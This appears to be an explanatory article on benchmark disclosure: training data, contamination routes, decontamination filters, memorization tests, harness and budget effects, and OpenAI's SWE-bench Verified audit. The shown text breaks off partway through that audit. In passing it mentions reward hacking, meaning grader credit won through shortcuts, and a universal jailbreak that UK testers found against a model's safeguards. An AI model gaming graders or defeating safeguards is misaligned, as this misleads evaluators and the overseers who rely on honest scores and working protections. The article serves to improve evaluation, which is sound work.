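# What AI labs should disclose about benchmark results: training data, contamination checks, tools and inference budget

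## What a benchmark score is and what a reader cannot see in it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI systems. When an AI lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes a table with one figure for each benchmark, called the headline score. A longer document, the system card (also called a model card or model report), describes the model's training, tests and risks. Benchmark results have influenced the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a poor result on a 1987 speech benchmark helped to reduce funding for AI research, and how a good result on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, restored it in 2012.

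A headline score depends on the model, but also on the data the lab trained it on, the software around it during the test, how much computation it could use, and the rules for grading its answers. Readers can't see these other factors in a results table unless the lab reports them.

### From a trained model to a percentage

A lab begins with pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In post-training, the lab shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. An evaluator then places the finished model in a harness, the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. The model works through the tasks under an inference budget, which limits the tokens (word fragments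 the model reads and writes), attempts, time and money it may use on each task. Finally, a grader scores the results.

Software repair is a good example because the grading is mechanical. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from real bug reports, or "issues", on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. One of its tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In the issue, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checked each name against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. Ending the pattern in `\Z` instead fixes the bug.

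The system under test receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django's code from before the repair. It must return a patch, that is, a change to the code. It does not see the tests that will grade the patch, which come in two kinds:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's own test file, includes tests that submit a name ending in a line break and expect Django to reject it.
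- Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the original repair, and so catch a patch that breaks something else. A test of the minimum password length would do this job.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch has to pass both sets of tests to count. It does not have to resemble the human programmer's patch. Grosse had suggested changing both the start and the end of the pattern, but the programmer who made the repair kept the old start after finding that it behaved the same as the new one. Both versions reject the bad username.

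The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Jimenez and colleagues collected the tasks from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue and altered the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and discarded any change without a fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of them. A year later OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests. It selected 500 of the tasks that passed for SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in launch tables. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists a growing number of successors, for other programming languages, for issues with screenshots and for longer jobs. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) instead draws its ten tasks from code licensed from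 private companies.

Private code is attractive for testing because a model may have already seen public code and its repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that testers gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the identifier of the Django username task. The model wrote out the task description and the repair, including the line numbers. This is contamination, which means exposure to test questions, answers or close variants, in training or during the test, that raises a score without improving the ability being measured. A model that remembers the `\Z` repair submits the same patch as one that works it out, and the grader gives both the same mark.

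### One model, several true scores

Elicitation, the methods evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance, can greatly change its score. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early harness that only fetched some files for the model to read and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR, and both figures are correct.

Recent launch tables contain similar gaps. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the scores that different labs published for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% and Meta reported 50.3%. Labs marking down their rivals would not explain this gap, since Meta's figure is nearly twice Anthropic's. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported the higher score, 75.4% compared with Meta's 68.3%. Marie attributes such gaps to some mixture of differences in benchmark revision, harness, tools, budget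 and scoring. Without fuller disclosure, readers outside the labs cannot tell which of these factors caused a particular gap.

Many separate choices can produce a different score from the same model, or make two models' scores hard to compare:

- Labs may run different subsets of the tasks: on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI long used 477 of the 500, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, while the research group behind Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page uses 484.
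- The wording of the prompt and the randomness of the model's sampling can shift results, though when Epoch AI, in *Why benchmarking is hard*, varied both on a 198-question science test, the spread from 74% to 80% was no more than chance could explain.
- A change of harness moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, in Epoch AI's account.
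- Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model thinks, varies between releases: Anthropic switched reasoning off for Claude 4's SWE-bench Verified runs and on for Claude Opus 4.6's.
- An evaluator may let a model answer many times and take the majority vote, as OpenAI did on a mathematics contest with 64 answers for its o1 model and 8 for o3.
- A time limit can turn a success into a failure: Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, found that 22 of 81 runs cut off by the clock had already produced a passing patch.
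- The machines that run the test can shift scores by more than the few points between leading models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).
- The programming interface through which the evaluator reaches the model can matter too, and the Chinese lab MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own interface and the common standard.
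- Safeguards may stop a model from attempting a task, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes a single model on offer under two names with two levels of them.
- Graders differ over reward hacking, which means getting credit from the scorer through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task; Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives such passes a zero, and a grader who never looks for them gives full marks.

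How much the harness matters today is a point of real disagreement. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports an experiment at Shandong University that ran the same models in three harnesses on nearly 500 programming tasks. The most elaborate harness and the most minimal one came out equivalent to within five percentage points, though the third did worse. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tried two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, of which only the largest stood clear of statistical noise. Arjmandi found almost no average difference between vendors' own harnesses and a neutral one. But for Claude Opus 4.8 that average concealed a 9-point deficit on repository tasks and a lead of nearly 24 points on contest problems. (There were only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the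 data, so the second figure needs a repeat.)

Well-made harnesses now seem to differ less in how many tasks they solve than crude and good harnesses did in 2024, but they still differ in cost. The Shandong researchers found up to a threefold difference in cost per task, and Golev found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. These differences matter to someone who is about to pay for bug fixes, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model can fix bugs.

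That suggests a lab should disclose a detail if knowing it could change what a reader concludes. If a lab solves 400 of the 477 tasks and announces 83.9%, its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 80.0% to 84.6%, depending on how it would have done on the 23 tasks it left out. That 4.6-point uncertainty is large compared with recent progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the best published score rose six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the half-year before February 2026. A one-line footnote would reveal the uncertainty. Epoch AI notes that the way engineers split a model across several chips has a measurable but small effect. Few readers would change their conclusions on learning this detail, so a lab can leave it to an appendix.

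### Three kinds of claim

Whether a detail could change a conclusion depends on the conclusion. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts evaluators' claims into three kinds. OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators, but the scheme works equally well for a lab's own results.

| Claim | Set-up it requires | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this type when the test draws out its best | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ | Harness, tools and elicitation methods; budget allowed; tokens, cost and time; why the set-up is a credible proxy for the capability |
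| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B under shared conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed in advance | The shared tasks, tools, harness, scoring and budget; cost; known limitations |
| Robustness of safeguards: the protections withstand a given sort of attack | The strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | The behavior at issue; the safeguards switched on; the attack strategy, its harness and its budget |

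Leaving out the inference budget does the most damage to a capability claim. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the top of the range. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI advises evaluators to say so. A reader who sees the score without the budget may well mistake it for the most the model can do.

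Tuning a harness to one model helps to show the best that model can do, but it also makes comparisons with models that had no such help unfair. In the first week of September 2026, four labs published scores on the programming benchmark DeepSWE: 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Marie shows that these scores did not come from a single experiment, though they look like a ranking, and that the launch tables around them mixed labs' own runs with figures copied from leaderboards and competitors' announcements. Google and Meta disclosed the copying in their methodology documents, but presenting the figures together in tables still encouraged readers to compare them.

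OpenAI's proposed remedy for programming tests is a common open-source harness, and it gives its own Codex CLI as an example. A competitor might reasonably object that this would favour OpenAI's models. Arjmandi's data partly address this objection. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% of tasks in OpenAI's own harness and 54.4% in a neutral one, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true advantage of using OpenAI's harness could be nearly seven points.

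The result of a safeguard test depends on how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards. When the UK institute tested the protections on GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and then built a custom harness to apply it repeatedly. A lab that had tried only plain requests could truthfully report a high refusal rate, but a reader could infer very little from it about how the safeguards would hold up against experts. A safeguard test sets out to measure refusals, but in a capability test a refusal hides what the model might have done, so the report needs to give the number of refusals so that readers can allow for them.

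### Disclosure is not validity

A lab could report every item in the table and still have run a bad test. One SWE-bench task was to fix an option that the scikit-learn software library was ignoring. To pass the hidden test, the model's code had to issue a warning in the exact wording that the original programmers had chosen in a discussion the model never saw. A reader can't judge a model's programming skill from a failure on that task, however thoroughly the lab documents it.

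Such problems can affect much of a benchmark. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A lab that had followed the original advice and disclosed everything would have accurately reported a faulty measurement. Similar doubts exist outside programming. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) covers around 100 publications whose main subject is the limitations of benchmarks.

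A benchmark is valid if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Disclosure lets outsiders check whether it does. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the broken tasks because they had the problem statements, the tests and the models' attempts, not just a percentage score.

Model cards, and the reporting standards that came after them, already request many of these details. A reader can put the essential ones as questions:

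1. What data did the lab train the model on, and up to what date?
2. How did the lab check for contamination, and which questions did it exclude?
3. Which model, harness, tools, web access and safeguards made up the tested system?
4. How many tokens and attempts, and how much time and money, could the system spend on each task?
5. How did the lab count failures, refusals, broken tasks and passes won by a shortcut?
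6. If the score went up, how much of the gain came from post-training?
7. Does the lab have other results that contradict the headline score?
8. What has the lab withheld, and for what reason?

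## What to report about the training data

Django's programmers discussed and fixed the username bug in public, years before any lab trained the models now on sale. A model's result on that task depends partly on whether its training data contained Django's code, the discussion of the bug or a copy of SWE-bench itself, and only the lab can check this for a closed model.

Readers don't need an inventory of the corpus to interpret one score. They need five facts, each of which can change what the score means:

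- The types of source. A lab that trained on public code has probably trained on some of SWE-bench's repairs, and a lab that trained on its users' conversations may have picked up test questions that users pasted in.
- The training cutoff, after which the lab collected no more data. Post-training can use newer material than pretraining, so a lab may have two dates to give.
- Synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote, and the names of those models. A model that has memorized a benchmark can pass its questions on, reworded, in the text it writes for a successor. It can also pass on facts from after the date when the lab stopped collecting web pages.
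- Licensed or purchased sets of tasks. Suppose a lab buys 5,000 bug-repair exercises with hidden tests. None of them has to come from SWE-bench for the purchase to raise the lab's SWE-bench score.
- The benchmark's source material, such as the repositories, papers or exams from which its authors made the questions.

### Four routes from the corpus to the score

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the remedy it gets past. Information that gives away an answer, they reason, can concern the question itself, the material its author worked from, a later event that settled the answer, or the whole family of questions to which it belongs. They call the corresponding routes direct, derivative, temporal and distributional. (A fifth type covers answers that a model finds during the test, which is a matter of tools and web access.)

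A private test set, the usual defense, solves little of the problem. Clinical genetics, from which Angulo and colleagues take several examples, illustrates this. Suppose researchers at a hospital read published case reports, write questions asking which gene causes each patient's disease, and keep the questions on a machine that no AI lab can access.

Keeping a benchmark secret prevents direct contamination, because neither the questions nor their answers can enter a training corpus. Public benchmarks lack this protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic searched its training data and found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Paraphrases and translations of a question also count as direct contamination, and they are harder to find. Angulo and colleagues cite a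 2023 experiment in which rephrased test questions got past word-matching filters and raised a small model's scores to GPT-4's level.

Derivative contamination can happen even if a benchmark never leaks. The hospital's questions stay secret, but the case reports have been on the web for years, and a model trained on them can match a patient to a gene without working anything out. Anthropic found this problem with MMMU-Pro, a benchmark built from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. A large fraction of its images were in the training data, mostly through textbooks, homework-help sites and bulk collections of documents, and the textbooks would have been available even if MMMU-Pro had been kept private.

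Angulo and colleagues use the same rule to separate direct contamination from derivative contamination. They ask whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. A model that recalls the Django repair could have learned it from a copy of SWE-bench, which is direct contamination, or from Django's own repository, which is derivative, and the patch would look the same in both cases.

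In temporal contamination, the answer becomes public after the evidence in the question but before the training cutoff. One of the hospital's questions might ask a model to predict, from evidence published up to 2023, a gene that researchers identified in 2025. A model with a 2026 cutoff only has to recall the discovery. The question may be only a week old, so a search for matching text finds nothing. Vetting the question's sources doesn't help either, since none of them contains the answer.

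Even if the hospital wrote only about patients whose disease nobody has yet explained, its questions might still be too similar in form to the training data. This is the distributional route. Angulo and colleagues give the example of newly written math word problems. Models that score highly on them often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, because they learned a template that was enough to solve the original problems.

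Keeping a test private can stop a model from training on its answers, but the model can still practice on similar questions, as a correction by Anthropic shows. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training puzzles, then corrected this to say that the training data had also drawn on the public test puzzles. The reported scores came from a semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained, so the correction does not imply that the model had seen the answers. But the model had practiced on more puzzles of the same kind than the first version indicated.

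Practice of this kind may not be contamination, just as studying old exam papers isn't considered cheating. Angulo and colleagues argue that prior exposure becomes contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability claimed. Practice on ARC puzzles is fair preparation if a lab claims only that its model is good at ARC puzzles, but it weakens a claim that the model can infer unfamiliar rules in general. The boundary is hard to draw, and Angulo and colleagues have yet to test their scheme against a broad set of documented cases. A lab can report the practice without deciding whether it counts as contamination.

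| Route | What closes it | What the lab should report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Keeping the questions and answers out of the corpus | Whether questions, answers or paraphrases entered any stage of training, including through synthetic data |
| Derivative | Control over the questions' sources, or questions that require combining several sources | Whether the repositories, papers or exams behind the questions were in the corpus |
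| Temporal | Questions whose answers nobody knew at the cutoff | The cutoff for each stage of training, beside the date on which the answers became public |
| Distributional | Altered questions that need the same skill, with both scores reported | Purchased, licensed or synthetic tasks in the benchmark's format |

### What a date can rule out

The training cutoff date is the easiest of these facts to publish, and it can be strong evidence that a model did not see the test problems in training. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high school students write proofs for six problems. Anthropic also reported that the contest, held on March 21 and 22, came after the model's training cutoff.

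The card's section on training data gives no date for that cutoff. Elsewhere, the card says that an early version of the model went into internal use on February 24, 25 days before the contest began, so that version cannot have been trained on the problems. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word about the cutoff, because the score belongs to the final version and a lab can keep training a model after its staff begin to use it. But Anthropic's claim is specific and consistent with the timeline.

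Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 42.3% on the same contest. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training data. If both dates are right, neither model could have trained on the problems, so leaked solutions do not explain the 55-point gap.

Even an olympiad problem published after the model's training data was collected may closely resemble an old one, since decades of olympiad problems are on the web with full solutions. Whether this undermines the score depends on what the lab claims it shows. Human contestants study the same old problems, so the result is good evidence that the model can solve olympiad problems. It is weaker evidence of ability in mathematics that looks nothing like an olympiad.

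ArXivMath shows what can happen when a benchmark's date coincides with a model's training cutoff. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, makes a new edition of this benchmark every month from the abstracts of papers on arXiv, a public archive of research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on the June 2026 edition. The model's cutoff was also June 2026. Anthropic says that the training data may have included some of the abstracts, but that it has not verified this and cannot rule out some contamination.

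The main contamination risk here comes from the abstracts used to make the problems. An abstract usually contains the answer to the problem made from it, so a model could see the answer in training even if nobody leaked the benchmark.

Mythos 5.1's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is small enough that three abstracts could account for it. Anthropic ran each of the edition's 49 problems four times, and 179 of the 196 answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73% on MathArena's leaderboard, equivalent to 170 correct answers out of 196. Three of the abstracts might have been in Mythos 5.1's training data, and without them it might have failed those three problems on every run. In that case, it would have had only 167 correct answers without the abstracts, or 85.2%, which is below GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Nothing shows that this happened, and a reader would also want to know OpenAI's cutoff before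 trusting the comparison.

Anthropic deserves credit for printing the warning, which most readers would not have thought to ask for. But 49 abstracts are few enough to search for, and Anthropic had already searched an earlier corpus for CharXiv questions. Even a more exact date would have helped, since "June 2026" could mean the first of the month or the last. If Anthropic had named the day, readers could have counted how many of the 49 abstracts came later, and Anthropic could have reported a separate score for those.

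The June edition wouldn't raise that worry for Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January 2026, according to Anthropic's help page. So it makes little sense to call a benchmark clean without naming a model, because an edition that is clean for one release may not be for the next, a few months later.

A reader should check what a date covers before relying on it. Anthropic uses the term "training data cutoff" in one card and "knowledge cutoff date" in another, while its help page lists the month up to which each model "was trained on data". These may all refer to the same thing. But if a cutoff covers only the web pages in pretraining, it does not account for exercises that contractors wrote for post-training two months later.

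The relevant date for a benchmark is the day its answers became public, which may be long before its release. A test published in September 2026 is newer than the cutoff of Mythos 5.1, but if it was assembled from 2019 exam papers, the model could have seen the answers in material derived from those papers. If a benchmark is older than the cutoff, the model could have seen its answers, but someone still has to find out whether it did.

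Labs also report their own training cutoffs. For this reason, Angulo and colleagues enter "unknown" for temporal contamination in a sample disclosure for a genetics benchmark. The evidence about dates is strongest when a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, were already public when the questions appeared. Anyone who downloaded such a model before the olympiad can run it on the problems afterwards without relying on the lab's statement.

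### What the labs now say

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also states that the company's web crawler follows websites' instructions and doesn't access password-protected pages. Apart from the cutoff date, almost all of this had appeared in the Mythos Preview card in April. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of Anthropic's November card, found no meaningful differences in that card's training summary either.

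Such a passage has some use for a website owner. Someone reading a benchmark table learns from it that the training data includes synthetic data and private datasets, but not which models wrote the synthetic data or whether any of the private datasets contain benchmark-style tasks.

OpenAI's standard description is shorter. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists publicly available information from the internet, information from partnerships with third parties, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI uses the same description for its other models. The mention of users is useful because people paste test questions into chatbots. The description gives no cutoff date and does not mention text written by models. The section on data and training is still short in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it begins on page 6 and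 the next section begins on page 7, in a document of more than 70 pages.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro has a longer list of source types, including crawled pages, downloadable public datasets, commercially licensed data, data from users of Google's products, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell from the list whether the licenses covered news archives or programming exercises.

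The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, disclosed much more in the same month. It published the training data for its Olmo 3 models along with the weights, so anyone can search the corpus for a benchmark question. Other open-weight labs rarely publish their training data. Downloadable weights let an outsider rerun a test, but they don't show what the model was trained on.

Outside measurements also show that companies disclose little about training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the website of a project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, reports that companies scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, and again in 2025 on both of its data headings, acquisition and properties. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That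 fall somewhat exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers also added new indicators, some of them about data acquisition, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

A company can rank well overall and still disclose little about its training data. Among the six companies that the project scored in all three years, Anthropic rose to second place in 2025, while OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to the bottom two. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* lists training data as one of four topics on which the whole industry is opaque. Anthropic's repeated paragraph is consistent with both findings.

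Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, providers name the largest public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, and describe any licensed data, user data and synthetic data. They also give the month in which they last acquired data.

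These summaries should help with source types and cutoffs, but they are too coarse to settle a question about one benchmark. If a provider lists github.com among its domains, a reader learns that SWE-bench's source material could have been in the corpus, but not whether the Django repository remained after the provider's filtering. The Act's drafters wanted breadth more than technical detail, partly to protect trade secrets.

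### Secrecy and the narrow question

Labs have reasons for saying little about their training data. A well-chosen corpus is expensive to assemble and would help a competitor, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe GPT-4's training data in 2023. Copyright is another reason. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated books, and after that a lab's lawyers will be reluctant to publish a list of sources. The corpora are also so large that a lab may not know everything in its own.

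These are all good reasons not to publish the corpus, but much weaker reasons not to answer a narrow question, such as whether the training data included the 12 repositories from which SWE-bench takes its tasks. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a yes, because any lab that trains on public code would probably give the same answer. Anthropic has already made several admissions of this sort, about CharXiv, MMMU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, and they seem to be of little use to a rival.

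The copyright concern still partly applies. When Anthropic explained that MMMU-Pro's images had entered its training data through textbooks and homework-help sites, it gave textbook publishers information they might want. A lab that gave even narrow answers like this for a hundred benchmarks would roughly describe a fair portion of its corpus. A lab with this concern could confirm that a benchmark's source material was present without identifying the copies. That would be enough for someone reading a score, who doesn't need the publisher's name.

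Asking about one benchmark also reduces the problem of scale, because a lab can search for particular questions without cataloging everything else. But sometimes a lab can search hard and still not know whether its training data includes the benchmark. For example, Anthropic reports that some answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, have leaked online and probably ended up in its pretraining data, with no easy way to identify them.

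Angulo and colleagues would let labs answer "unknown" in such cases, provided they give the reason. The reason can be that no reporter could establish the fact, that the lab could have checked it but didn't, or that the lab knows it but is keeping it confidential. Outside evaluators can often say that they have no way to check a closed corpus. The company that assembled the corpus has less excuse, at least for the direct and derivative routes. For the distributional route, even outsiders have little excuse, since they can alter the questions and run the model again without seeing any training data. Under this scheme, Anthropic's entry for ArXivMath would be "unknown: not assessed", and a reader could reasonably ask the company to assess it.

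## How to report contamination checks and excluded questions

To deal with contamination, a lab can remove benchmark material from the training data, test whether the finished model has memorized the questions, rescore it without the suspect questions, or drop the benchmark. Each step misses something, so readers need to know which rule the lab applied at each one and how many questions that rule affected.

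### Removing questions before training

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how Anthropic removed benchmark material before training, a process called decontamination. The cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview refer readers to that description.

Anthropic first removed any document that contained five or more question-and-answer pairs copied word for word from a benchmark. This works well against web pages that reproduce a whole multiple-choice test, but forum threads that quote only four questions with their answers stay in the corpus.

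For longer questions, Anthropic used approximate matching. It split the benchmarks and the training documents into overlapping runs of 20 tokens, and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of these runs with a benchmark. A lightly edited copy of a question can get past this rule. A 100-token question contains 81 runs, and changing one token in the middle breaks 20 of them. Changing three tokens, spaced well apart, leaves only 21 runs intact, or 26%. Anthropic doesn't specify what the 40% is a share of. If it is a share of the training document, a long web page could quote an entire question and stay far below the limit.

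Other developers use different settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a filter that looks for matching runs of eight tokens, gives rare phrases more weight than common ones and requires a closer match for short questions. Shorter runs catch more edited copies but cause more false alarms. The report also notes that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *IronLLM* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to search by meaning. The search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then counts a close match only if it tests the same thing as the benchmark question. The IronLLM team ran this search on the fine-tuning data and used ordinary word matching for the pretraining data.

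Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique run of characters that marks a document as not to be used for training. Anthropic also filtered on these strings. This method misses any question that was copied without its string, and it can also fail for reasons that outsiders can't see. According to a LessWrong post, *reasons to care about canary strings*, Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce a canary string, though Anthropic's filter should have removed every document that contained one. Gemini 3 Pro can too, which is less surprising because Google filters on the text of benchmark questions and ignores the strings. A Google employee replied that filtering on the text is the stronger method, since it catches a question whether or not the string is attached, but that they would prefer to do both. A model that can reproduce the string hasn't necessarily seen any test questions, because blog posts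 about evaluation sometimes include it.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a filter that dropped any training sample whose image had the same perceptual hash as a benchmark image. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. The filter does not check text, such as the CharXiv questions and answers that stayed in the corpus.

After all this filtering, Anthropic searched the Opus 4.5 training data by hand for fragments of each benchmark. It found low contamination for many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, but not for AIME, an American high school mathematics contest. One AIME question asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The contestant must write the probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator.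 Near the end of its solution, Claude Opus 4.5 mistakenly subtracted an empty set that its formula had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237.

Anthropic found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all got through the filters, partly because of small differences in formatting. When it reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, it added that contamination may have inflated the score. The warning is welcome, but Anthropic didn't estimate the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether to subtract one point or thirty.

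A lab that reports decontamination should therefore give the matching rule, including its length and cut-off, the benchmarks it covered, the amount of material it removed, and any contaminated material it later found still in the data. Saying only "We decontaminated our training data" does not rule out what happened with AIME.

### Testing the finished model for memory

Filters leave some benchmark text in the training data, so the next step is to examine the model itself. The most direct test is to give the model the beginning of a benchmark question and ask it for the rest.

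Word-for-word completion is not conclusive evidence of contamination. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), a study of how often completion tests err, cites evidence that models can complete some passages they never trained on, because the ending is predictable. The tests can also miss contamination. The study cites an experiment in which a brief stage of reinforcement learning concealed contamination that earlier fine-tuning had introduced. Nearly every current model goes through reinforcement learning, so a clean result on a completion test is weaker evidence than it seems.

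*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant that makes guessing harder. The test hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did this much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still did it sometimes on the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. The rate on new questions is therefore a useful baseline, and only a higher rate on an existing benchmark suggests memorization.

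Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token:

- *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test based on the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark file has no reason to find its published order more probable than a shuffled one. If the published order beats all of 999 random shuffles, the chance of that happening by luck is one in a thousand.
- *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a test called CoDeC, which places other examples from the benchmark in front of a question. Extra examples usually make a model more confident about unfamiliar text, but they tend to disrupt recall of memorized text. The contamination score is the share of questions on which confidence falls.

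A closed lab can run both tests on its own models, but outsiders rarely get the probabilities. The tests are also fragile. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which similar signals were weak on modern models and small changes in wording changed the result. Angulo and colleagues conclude that probing from outside cannot verify that a closed model has not seen a benchmark.

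A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because a model can memorize a question without this changing its answer. *Excess Separability* takes this distinction between memorization and its effect on answers from earlier work. For example, a model may recite a question it would have solved anyway, in which case memorization did not raise its score.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

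A February 2026 audit led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified. The audit began because progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

It took the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

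- In 49 tasks (35.5%) the tests were too narrow, rejecting correct repairs that differed in some detail from the original. One task for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, could only be passed by a patch containing a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%) the tests were too wide, checking for things the description never mentioned. A task for SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
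- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had assorted faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks. But the 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

A model with no inside knowledge should fail most of the tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, from Django, the hidden tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added an option of that name around version 4.1, which OpenAI traces to the release notes. Flawed tests and contamination therefore make each other worse, because a model that has seen the answer has a bigger advantage when the hidden requirement is more arbitrary.

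OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorization on all 500 tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, original repair and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of the model being tested. GPT-5 could change its prompts as it went and could write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When it found strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

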